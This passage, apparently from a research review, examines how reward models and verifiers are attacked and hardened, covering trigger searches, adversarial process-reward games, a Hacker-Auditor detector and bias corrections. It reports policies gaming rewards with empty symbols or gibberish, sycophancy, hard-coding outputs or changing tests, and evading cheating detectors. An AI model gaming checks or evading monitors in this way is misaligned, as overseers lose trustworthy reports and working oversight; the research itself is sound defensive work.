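*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searches for triggers without starting from a list of known ones. It builds strings of up to seven tokens from a language model's own predictions of how a solution might begin, then keeps those that change the model's verdict from no to yes. A policy might plausibly write such strings, unlike those that most gradient-based searches produce.

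The researchers ran the search on six general-purpose models and tested the resulting strings on Master-RM. Depending on the dataset, at least one of the new strings fooled it on 2–10% of the questions, compared with 2–11% for Multi-sub RM, its unpatched predecessor. The old triggers fooled Master-RM on almost none of the questions. So the patch had removed the errors it was tested for, but it barely helped against strings from a different search.

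The comparison doesn't include NaturalReasoning, the one dataset on which the patch had made a clear difference. The rates also look higher than the earlier ones partly because a question counts if any string in a large pool succeeds. But the search targeted other models, and one that targeted Master-RM directly might find more. When the researchers appended the strings to a complete but wrong solution, neither verifier accepted any, so the remaining weakness concerns responses that don't attempt a solution.

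Li and colleagues also ran the kind of training test that was missing, using a different verifier, Qwen3-30B. They used it to reward policies on two datasets, before and after training it to reject the strings they had found. The policies got no examples of the strings. Eight of 20 runs with the original verifier collapsed into collecting reward for wrong answers, compared with none of 20 with the patched one. If the patch made no difference, the chance of all eight collapses falling among the unpatched runs would be about 1 in 600. This is good evidence that a patch made from examples found by search can prevent errors that a policy would otherwise find on its own, at least for one verifier and one training set-up.

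### More accurate on tests, easier to exploit in training

Training on ordinary graded answers made Multi-sub RM much harder to fool than the model it came from, but in one experiment by Huang and colleagues, such training made a verifier easier to fool. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier, to improve on the language model in their hybrid. The new verifier was better by ordinary measures. On the answers that the rules could not confirm, the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

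The problem was worse in reinforcement learning. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell, and the policy's accuracy later collapsed. The policy had learned to write a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Even at its best, before the collapse, the policy scored 55.6, barely above the result with rules alone.

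The researchers then built 13 kinds of attack, including the two that the policy had found, and tried them on 471 problems. Further training of the verifier had raised the success rate of misleading opening phrases from 22% to 35% and that of hidden instructions from 5% to 16%, but had lowered that of gibberish from 21% to 11%. Single symbols and similar empty answers succeeded 24% of the time before the extra training and 30% after it. The original verifier therefore had much the same weakness, yet no policy exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to do so. But an equally weak policy did exploit the retrained verifier, so luck in exploration, or one symbol that works unusually well, may matter more than the average success rate.

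Part of the increase may also come from the prompts. The researchers included the question in the prompts for trained verifiers to provide more context, but apparently not in those for the general-purpose models. Zhao's experiment suggests that including the question can by itself raise the false-positive rate considerably. This difference in prompts might also explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of empty answers in Huang's tests but most of them in Zhao's.

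The two xVerify models did much better than the other verifiers. They give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first, and no attack among the six main types succeeded more than 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with the larger xVerify model, the rewards it gave stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that written reasoning gives an attack more to interfere with, and that training on a plain right-or-wrong decision teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. Zhao's results count against the first explanation, since the large models in those tests also had to answer yes or no immediately and still accepted most empty answers. xVerify's resistance is more likely due to its training than to its output format.

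### A game over single steps

Verifiers cannot catch a wrong argument that ends in the right answer. Process reward models are meant to catch these errors by grading each step, but labels for individual steps are expensive. Some methods infer the labels from the final answer, which hides the same errors. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead takes correct steps from the written solutions in the MATH dataset and trains a generator to corrupt them. Its method, APRM, alternates between training the generator and training the critic, whereas Adv-RM trained each attacker against a fixed preference model.

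In each round, the generator rewrites a correct step. The critic reads the question, the solution so far and the new step, then classifies the new step as correct or incorrect. A program that the paper calls an oracle compares the new step with the original and supplies the label.

| Oracle's label for the new step | Critic's verdict | Generator's payoff | Critic's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
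| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

One example in the paper uses a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, all odd numbers on the die double, and if it is even, all even numbers halve. The problem asks for the probability of a 2 on the second roll. The chance of a 2 is 2/6 after an odd first roll, which has probability 1/3, and 1/6 after an even one, which has probability 2/3. The correct answer is (1/3 × 2/6) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

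Early in training, the generator simply miscounted the odd faces. Later it wrote a step that calculated both chances correctly but took their plain average, (2/6 + 1/6)/2 = 1/4. If the critic accepts this step, the generator gets 1 point and the critic loses 1. The critic then trains on the step as an incorrect example, which makes it less likely to accept similar ones. If the critic rejects the step, the critic gains 1 point and the generator gets nothing, so the generator has to produce a subtler mistake to score.

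The penalty in the bottom two rows keeps the generator from merely rewording steps. Suppose an edit has probability q of being wrong, and the critic accepts wrong edits of this kind with probability f. The generator's expected payoff is qf − (1 − q). With f = 0.5, this is positive only if q is above 2/3. A very subtle edit is therefore worth making only if it is fairly likely to introduce an error.

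The generator and critic are both based on Llama 3.1 8B and train in turns, each receiving five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the critic's training examples are original steps, and the rest are corrupted steps from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The steps from earlier versions are meant to keep the critic able to detect errors that the generator no longer makes.

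Such games can cycle, as each player adapts to the other's last move. Juneja and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output to both payoffs, and use an optimiser that takes the previous update into account. They offer a proof that the game then converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They argue that the penalty and bonus make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy (roughly, shaped like a single rounded peak), and that this makes the whole game stable.

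That inference doesn't hold in general. Suppose one player chooses x and receives 2xy − x²/2, while the other chooses y and receives 2xy − y²/2. Each payoff has a single peak for any fixed choice by the opponent. But if both start at a small positive number and keep adjusting to raise their own payoffs, each increase gives the other a reason to go higher, and both choices grow without limit. A proof would also need the additions to outweigh the interaction between the players. The paper does not claim that training neural networks finds the equilibrium. Its experiments give better support for the variety bonus and the special optimiser. With GPT-OSS-20B writing the solutions, average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% without the bonus and to 79.2% without the optimiser.

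### Gains on harder problems

Juneja and colleagues tested the critic by having it guide four larger language models, which sampled up to five candidates for each step. The strongest rival critic was ReST-MCTS, which learns from steps collected by a tree search and doesn't adapt to the critic's weaknesses. The table shows the paper's results averaged over the four models.

| Test | ReST-MCTS | APRM | Difference |
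|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.4% | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% | +2.5 |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% | +1.6 |

There is no gain on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training data, and the largest gain is on olympiad problems. We would expect this pattern if the generator exposes the critic to errors that fixed data lack. However, the average gain is 2.3 points, while the paper's text reports 3.4. The text also reports that the largest gain is 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian entrance exam, but the individual results there average 3.1. The last two rows may be swapped, since AIME is a harder contest than AMC.

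The paper also claims that the advantage grows with the size of the model that writes the solutions, because critics trained on fixed data fall behind. This claim depends mainly on Gemma 3 27B, for which the paper reports that ReST-MCTS averages 7.6 points below the best prompting method. But ReST-MCTS scores higher than that method on four of the five tests and only 0.9 points lower on the other. The reported average must be wrong, because no consistent way of averaging these scores could produce a 7.6-point deficit.

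The reinforcement learning results are more impressive. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on MATH with different sources of reward. Accuracy on MATH500 was 80.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer, 83.0% with ReST-MCTS and 86.8% with APRM. On JEEBench, it was 48.2%, 51.6% and 58.6% respectively. A policy under training has more opportunity to exploit a critic than a model that picks from five candidates, so a gain in true accuracy here suggests that exploitation wasn't a serious problem at this level of optimisation. These accuracies don't measure how often a new generator could still deceive the finished critic, which would test the patch more directly.

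### When a correct step does not match the reference

The game depends on the oracle's labels. Steps are much harder to label than final answers because correct solutions to the same problem can have entirely different steps but must reach equivalent answers.

The oracle first checks that the new step is a plausible variant of the original. It limits the difference in length and the number of edits, and requires moderate similarity in meaning, as measured by a language model's vectors. It then looks for errors by comparing formulas and numbers with the original and checking for invalid algebra, misused theorems and inconsistent units. Finally, it compares the names, numbers and operators in the two steps.

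The paper's die example shows how this can go wrong. The original step stops after finding that the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3. The corrupted version continues to a final answer of 1/4. If the generator had used the right weights and reached 2/9, its formulas and numbers would still differ from those in the original step, so comparing the two steps can't distinguish the mistake from a correct solution that has got further. The corrupted version is also almost twice as long as the original, so it should have failed the printed limit on edits.

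The rule for combining the checks is unclear too. As printed, it seems to count a step as incorrect only if every check is positive. An ordinary arithmetic mistake would then not count, because it involves no misused theorem or inconsistent units. If one positive check were enough, many harmless rewordings would count as incorrect, because the check on names and numbers is positive for any moderate overlap. The code presumably uses a more sensible rule, but the paper's description is not enough to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

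Wrong labels do more damage in this game than random noise would, because the generator is rewarded for finding steps that the oracle mislabels. Suppose the generator writes a valid alternative step and the oracle labels it incorrect. A good critic will accept the step, so the generator gains a point and the critic loses one. The critic therefore learns to reject valid reasoning that departs from the reference. Adv-RM has a similar flaw, because its attacker is rewarded when the second critic underrates a good response.

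The training mix could add to this problem. All of the critic's correct examples are original steps from the dataset, and all of its incorrect ones come from the generator, so it could learn to recognise the generator's style instead of its errors. Neither problem seems to have been severe, since the critic helped four models whose writing differs from the reference solutions, and Juneja and colleagues report that it agreed with human labels for individual steps better than the rival critics did. Adding correct steps written by the generator would still be a simple safeguard.

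The errors that remained after training also reflect what the generator could produce. The critic accepted a proof that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function wasn't concave throughout. The oracle has a check for this kind of mistake, but Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator could seldom produce proofs containing it, so the critic had little chance to learn from them.

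## Training against several attacks at once, and flagging exploits with a separate detector

A patch built from exploits found by one kind of search may do little against those found by another, as happened with Master-RM. Two studies from 2026 try to overcome this limit. One trains a critic against several attacks together, while the other leaves the critic unchanged and trains a separate model to recognise exploits, so that a policy earns little reward for them.

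### Errors that a program can count

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) treats reward models as one kind of text scorer, along with the retrievers and rerankers that search engines use to find and order passages for a query. An attack on a scorer succeeds when a text already labelled as worse scores higher than one labelled as better, which a program can check. Success can be harder to judge when the target is a chatbot, because people must first agree on what counts as a harmful output.

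Three of the attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. HotFlip swaps use the critic's gradients to pick replacement tokens that should raise the score. Contextual swaps take replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. A fourth attack, sentence injection, adds an unrelated sentence to the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all. Another attack, for search models, inserts the query into an irrelevant passage.

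At each step, the editing attacks keep the 16 best versions of a response and try 16 new edits of each. They run for up to 512 steps, so they can try about 131,000 edited versions of one response. Tamber and colleagues ran them on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with three rejected responses, after removing prompts that any critic under test already got wrong.

The count relies on the assumption that an edited response is still worse than the chosen one. That assumption is safe for typos and gibberish, but contextual swaps can change what a response means. In one printed example, the rejected response explains how to build a generator of racial slurs. After 195 swaps, its second half tells the reader to check that the output isn't a slur and says that generating racist content is illegal. The critic is still wrong to score this response above a clear refusal, but the edits may justify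 part of the increase in score.

### Which training protects against which attack

To train against edits and injections, Tamber and colleagues make an altered copy of each response in the training data and add a penalty to the usual preference loss:

w × max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

A copy that scores 1 point above the original adds w to the loss, a copy 2 points above adds 4w, and a copy that scores lower adds nothing. This assumes only that a typo, a swapped token or an irrelevant sentence doesn't improve a response, so it needs no reference judge. Each copy contains one alteration, whereas the attacks can chain hundreds.

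Two more methods come from other areas. Projected gradient descent (PGD) slightly shifts the vectors that represent the tokens in the direction that most increases the loss, then trains the critic on the shifted input as well as the original. Paraphrase training penalises the critic for scoring a response and a rewording of it differently.

The researchers trained critics based on Llama 3.2 3B with each method at low, medium and high strength. The table shows the rank correlation between training strength and resistance to each attack. The signs for sentence injection are reversed here so that a positive number always means protection.

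| Attack | Trained on simple edits | Trained on HotFlip | PGD | Trained on injection | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| HotFlip swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Contextual swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Sentence injection | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on simple edits protects against HotFlip swaps about as well as training on HotFlip itself, and both help against contextual swaps, which were in no critic's training data. Protection transfers less well between edits and injections. For rerankers, training on simple edits even made sentence injection more successful.

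The correlations measure how consistently resistance improves, not how much it improves. The next table gives attack success rates at medium strength, with the average number of steps in brackets (a failed attack counts as 512). The combined critic trained on everything except paraphrases.

| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip swaps | Contextual swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
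| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Injection | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined critic has the best overall record at this strength, but a critic can get similar results without training on several attacks. Training on HotFlip alone at high strength reduced the success rates of the three editing attacks to 30%, 42% and 90%, with about the same accuracy as the combined critic. Compared with that, combining methods helped mainly against injection, which still succeeded 1.04% of the time after the HotFlip training.

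Contextual swaps still almost always succeed. They also produce the most readable text of the editing attacks, so they are probably the closest to what a policy would write.

Training can help even if attacks still often succeed afterward, because the attacker has to work much harder. But testing with a weak attack can make a patch look far better than it is. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever heavily on simple edits. This cut the success rate of a search with 8 versions per step and at most 128 steps from 72% to 9%, but it cut the success rate of the full search only from 99.7% to 78%.

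The penalty is also one-sided. It doesn't stop the critic from taking many points off a good response for one typo, and none of the attacks would detect that. REFORM's robustness test had the opposite gap because it measured only scores that were too low.

### Similar accuracy, better policies

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with critics and policies both based on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared an ordinary critic with combined critics at medium and high strength, under two weights for the KL penalty. Gemini 3 Flash judged the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The last column of the table shows how often a policy's answer beat or lost to that of the policy trained with the ordinary critic, with β = 0.02.

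| Critic | Development loss | Average accuracy | Wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.157 | 66.9% | – |
| Combined, medium | 0.154 | 67.8% | 46.1% to 39.9% |
| Combined, high | 0.158 | 67.1% | 45.8% to 38.9% |

Development loss is the preference loss on held-out pairs, without the added penalties. The high-strength critic did slightly worse on it than the ordinary critic but still produced a better policy. Its policy also won with β = 0.01, by 46.5% to 42.5%.

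These results suggest that the two critics were hard to distinguish by their scores on ordinary pairs, but that policy training revealed a difference. They don't show that a less accurate critic is better, because the losses differed by only 0.001 and the high-strength critic was slightly more accurate. Loss and accuracy also didn't predict the order of the two combined critics, since the medium one scored better on both but the difference between their policies was not statistically significant. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

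Policies trained with the combined critics also stayed closer to their starting model, which Tamber and colleagues take as a sign of less reward hacking. Staying close doesn't explain the better answers by itself, because doubling the KL penalty also keeps a policy close, and with the ordinary critic it lowered the win rate against the starting model from 55.5% to 52.5%.

The gains are modest, and the significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. It is also unclear which part of the training helped. Policies rarely write the typos and random tokens in the training data, so the penalties may have worked by making the critic less sensitive to small changes in general. Training policies with critics from each method alone would have tested this.

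### A Hacker and an Auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, keep the critic frozen and train two other models around it. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring responses. The Auditor is a small network that estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good and not an exploit. The Hacker's reward is

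critic's score + 0.5 × log A,

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. A response that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses 0.05 points, and one that it considers 10% likely to be genuine loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore looks for exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor trains on what the Hacker finds.

The Auditor takes as input the critic's internal representation of the response rather than the response's text. This representation is the 4,096 numbers from which the critic computes its score. Two responses can have the same score but very different representations, so these numbers may reveal an exploit that can't be detected from the score.

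The hard part is labelling the training examples. For genuine responses, Beigi and colleagues take preferred responses from the preference data that also pass a check specific to the task. They can't simply label all the Hacker's high-scoring responses as exploits, because some are good. So they compare each one with the preference pair for the same prompt, using two quantities:

- G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the chosen one, divided by the score gap between chosen and rejected. It is zero if the Hacker's response doesn't score higher.
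- C is the cosine between two directions in the critic's representation: from the rejected response to the chosen one, and from the rejected response to the Hacker's.

A response counts as an exploit if S = (1 − C) × G is high. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the chosen one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so that G = 2. If the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in nearly the same way as the chosen one does, with C = 0.9, S is 0.2. If it gets its score by differing in an almost unrelated way, with C = 0.1, S is 1.8.

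This rule has a weakness similar to Adv-RM's. If a response is better than the chosen one for a new reason, it will also move in a new direction, and the Auditor will learn to flag it as an exploit. An exploit that exaggerates what people preferred in the data will look genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss errors that follow the preference direction or come from the preference data.

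C mattered less than G. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit (0.5 is chance). AUC averaged 0.82 with the full rule, 0.78 with G alone, 0.74 with no filter and 0.70 with C alone. Exploits usually have low C and genuine responses high C. When the researchers tested on examples that reversed this link, the full Auditor's AUC fell only to 0.79, so it had learned more than the direction of the link.

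### The contrastive loss

The Auditor trains on the usual loss for yes-or-no classification plus a contrastive loss, which pulls its internal vectors for responses of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. For a response i and another response s of the same class, the term is

−log [e^(sim(i, s)/τ) / Σ e^(sim(i, a)/τ)],

where sim is cosine similarity, τ = 0.1, and the sum runs over all other responses a in the batch. Suppose the batch contains one other exploit and one genuine response. If an exploit has a similarity of 0.9 to the other exploit and 0.7 to the genuine response, the fraction is e^9 / (e^9 + e^7), or 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If both similarities are 0.9, the loss is 0.69.

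Adding this term raised the average AUC from 0.76 to 0.82. To keep the Hacker and the Auditor from cycling through the same strategies, the researchers kept up to 1,000 earlier exploits that the Auditor still had trouble detecting, and updated the Auditor mainly when the Hacker was succeeding.

### How the Auditor changes the reward

After this game, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on a gated reward:

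gated reward = critic's score × A^γ

The exponent γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula makes sense only for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 raises it. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so they would first have to be put on a suitable scale.

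Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), length bias (padding responses), and code gaming (passing visible tests by hard-coding outputs or changing the tests). The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B; results for Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B were similar.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
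|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of critics | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Critic retrained on Hacker's data | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
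| ARA (Auditor) | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ODIN trains a critic with separate outputs for length and quality, and InfoRM trains one to discard information that is irrelevant to preferences. Both reduced hacking but also reduced helpfulness, whereas ARA caused almost no loss of helpfulness.

A gate could reduce hacking just by shrinking the reward, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, but one control suggests that this isn't the main effect. An Auditor trained on random negative examples had an AUC of 0.58, close to chance, and the policy trained with it was sycophantic 49.2% of the time, not far below the 53.8% with a KL penalty alone. Most of the further drop to 36.4% with the properly trained Auditor therefore seems to depend on its ability to detect exploits.

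The detector's accuracy is harder to judge. On 1,000 responses with similarly high scores, the Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, judging from the text alone, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. But the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits from the Hacker, so recognising the source would help the Auditor. That can't fully explain its results, because the gate later had to distinguish between responses by the same policy. The paper also reports error rates of 6.8% and 8.6% for sycophancy, which imply an AUC of at least 0.85. The reported AUC is 0.82, so these numbers must come from different sets of responses.

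*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector that needs no examples of exploits. It models the critic's representations of responses written before reinforcement learning, then measures how many later responses are extreme outliers. A rise in outliers can warn a developer that the responses have changed, but an unusually good response may also be an outlier.

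### Transfer between kinds of hacking

A Hacker trained only on code gaming also became more sycophantic, at 58.7%, up from 36.2% for the starting model. One trained on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding problems, up from 4.2%. The starting model had no reinforcement learning, so these comparisons don't separate learning to exploit from other effects of that training.

The next table shows how policies performed when the Auditor was taken from another task. The starting model's figures match those of Llama 2 7B, so the KL-penalty row uses the Llama 2 7B results.

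| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| No Auditor, KL penalty | 57.6% | 271 | 47.9% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Protection carries over well between sycophancy and length bias. Beigi and colleagues call the transfer between these and code gaming weaker but still meaningful, though it is hardly better than a KL penalty alone. The Auditor's AUC was also only 0.55–0.62 when transferring to or from code gaming. Detection, like retraining, therefore works best on exploits similar to those in the training data. Training one Auditor on all three tasks had very little downside, so broader coverage may be possible if developers know which tasks to include.

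### Repairing the critic or withholding reward

The most useful baseline is the critic retrained on the Hacker's data, because it uses the same exploits in a conventional patch. It beat Adv-RM on all three measures of hacking, which suggests that the Hacker finds exploits closer to the ones policies use. But policies trained with this critic still gamed 32.3% of coding problems, compared with 18.4% for ARA.

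The gap may exist because the Auditor trained against a Hacker that kept adapting to it, while nobody searched the retrained critic for new errors. Several rounds of patching, as in Adv-RM, would have made a fairer comparison. Beigi and colleagues instead say that retraining is a one-time fix, which a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor works throughout training. Their explanation is less likely because the Auditor is frozen during policy training too, so the critic and the gate together amount to another fixed critic.

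Withholding reward leaves the critic's scores for ordinary responses unchanged, and developers can make the gate stricter without retraining anything. But they need access to the critic's internals, and a good response that the Auditor wrongly flags loses most of its reward. The gate also can't raise the reward for a good response that the critic scores too low, whereas a retrained critic could learn to score it correctly.

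### When the policy trains against the detector

A policy that trains on the gated reward can learn to satisfy the Auditor as well as the critic. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can withstand this because the Hacker has already searched harder for ways to evade it than the policy will. Their low hacking rates support this claim for the amount of training they used, but they don't report training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor. In a side experiment, they trained a Hacker on the gated reward itself while the Auditor was still learning. Its verified exploit yield was 0.44, which is lower than the 0.71 it had with its usual objective but still high enough to give some reason for caution.

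Other detectors have failed under such pressure. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised a policy whenever a detector flagged cheating on programming tasks, but in most runs the policy learned to cheat anyway. The detectors' accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well they worked. Simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy. A policy can learn to exploit a detector's errors only if they are systematic.

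They also found that strong penalties suppress cheating better but give the policy a stronger incentive to evade the detector. Dropping flagged responses from training instead gives the policy less information about what the detector responds to. When detectors read the policy's activations, dropping flagged responses prevented the policy from shifting those activations to escape detection, though it could still use exploits that the detector had missed from the start. ARA's gate is closer to a graded penalty, since every small reduction in the suspicion score increases the reward.

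A detector held up much better in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained it on a large set of labelled coding attempts and had it read the policy's activations. With a strong penalty, the share of cheating among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. A detector based on word frequencies failed under the same pressure. Its AUC on the policy's own passing solutions dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, far worse than chance, and cheating returned to 46%.

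The training data may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, the detectors that failed had not trained on examples of the exploit in question, while a detector that had trained on such examples suppressed the exploit. ARA's Auditor also trains on exploits from the task it will guard, which is an advantage. It also takes the critic's activations as input, which helps because a policy can influence them only through the text it writes. However, the policy could still find text that both the critic and the Auditor misjudge.

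## Finding and removing biases that can be named

A search can return a description of what a critic gets wrong, such as "prefers longer answers", instead of individual exploits. One description could cover a whole class of failures, including some that no search for exploits has produced. REFORM doesn't explain the failures it finds, but other researchers look for the explanation and then correct the critic for a named bias. A bias here is a tendency to reward or penalise a feature that doesn't affect how good a response is.

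### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers may score well because the reward model favors length, or because they tend to contain more useful information. A counterfactual test separates these explanations by comparing the scores of two versions of a response that differ in only one feature. If a 100-word answer scores 4.0 and the same answer padded to 200 words scores 5.5, the padding raised the score by 1.5 points.

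It is hard to change only one feature of a text. Extra words usually bring extra claims, repetition or hedging. Some features also limit each other. For example, a very short response has little room for exclamation marks (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). A language model used for rewriting also adds its own habits of style, and the reward model may react to those. Reber and colleagues (2024) reduce this last problem by rewriting twice. They have the language model change a feature and then change it back, and they compare the two rewrites so that both contain traces of the rewriter.

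### An explainer trained on the critic's reactions

Earlier counterfactual methods mostly tested a fixed list of features. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to compare two responses and describe behaviours that may explain why the critic scores one higher. This model is smaller than GPT-4o and learns by imitating descriptions that GPT-4o wrote for a set of response pairs. It then proposes many descriptions for each pair, and the researchers remove duplicates.

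Each remaining description goes through two counterfactual tests. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Descriptions that pass both tests become the chosen examples for further training with DPO, and an equal number of others become the rejected ones. The table shows how often descriptions passed both tests. The attribute-based method is by Jiang and colleagues and was also a baseline for REFORM.

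| Critic | Attribute-based method | GPT-4o | Best of three trained explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

Training on the critic's reactions clearly helps, but more than half of the best explainer's descriptions still fail. If any change in the right direction counts as a pass, rewrites that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests about 25% of the time. The rewriter may cause some of the failures, since a correct description fails the test if the rewrite also damages the response.

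To patch a critic, He and colleagues pick out the descriptions that seem unrelated to quality. They add each described behaviour to rejected responses from human preference data, check that the chosen response is still better, and fine-tune the critic on the new pairs. They report that this made the critics more resistant to reward hacking on benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability to judge responses.

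The method uses no predefined list of biases, but its training data include two collections of known reward-hacking patterns, so it may find those more easily than new ones. The patch is also one-sided, like Adv-RM's, because it inserts the behaviour only into rejected responses. It could therefore reverse a bias instead of removing it.

### Biases that a linear correction can remove

Such a reversal seems to have happened with length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five critics: the two Skywork models that TOMPA attacked, a smaller Skywork model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems and paired a wrong solution of about 184 words with a correct one written in either about 171 or about 477 words. A critic without a length bias should prefer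 the correct solution equally often at both lengths.

The DeBERTa critic was near chance at choosing the correct solution over the wrong one when the correct one was concise, but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several of the newer critics had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong solution when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and had apparently overcorrected.

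All five critics also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answers, the critics' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The critics even scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it, although an honest expression of doubt makes a wrong answer less misleading.

The correction needs only a small set of contrasting examples and no retraining. For uncertainty, Fein and colleagues average the critic's internal representations of hedged answers, subtract the average for direct answers, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p. They then replace the representation h of any new response with

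h − (p · h)p,

which has no component along p, and compute the score from that.

This substantially reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the correction for uncertainty, the critics preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers on questions where they did not. So the critics' representations contained information about how reliable their judgments were, but a general bias against hedging had obscured it.

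The correction did not fix two biases, sycophancy and a sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these depend on context and are entangled with other features. Agreement with the user, for example, is a fault only when the user is wrong, so removing everything that represents agreement would also remove something useful.

### Corrections that overshoot

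Some popular tests cannot distinguish removing a bias from reversing it. In the hard part of RM-Bench, the better response has the plainer style, while in the easy part it has the more elaborate one. A reward model that penalised elaborate style would do very well on the hard part.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example of this. They tested a length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al., 2025), which fits a smooth curve to scores by length and subtracts it. With the FsfairX critic, accuracy rose from 50% to 80% on the hard part but fell from 88% to 60% on the easy part, and overall accuracy stayed at 71%. Their own method, which holds neurons associated with five style features at their median values, avoided this trade-off but changed the critic's accuracy on either part by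 less than one percentage point.

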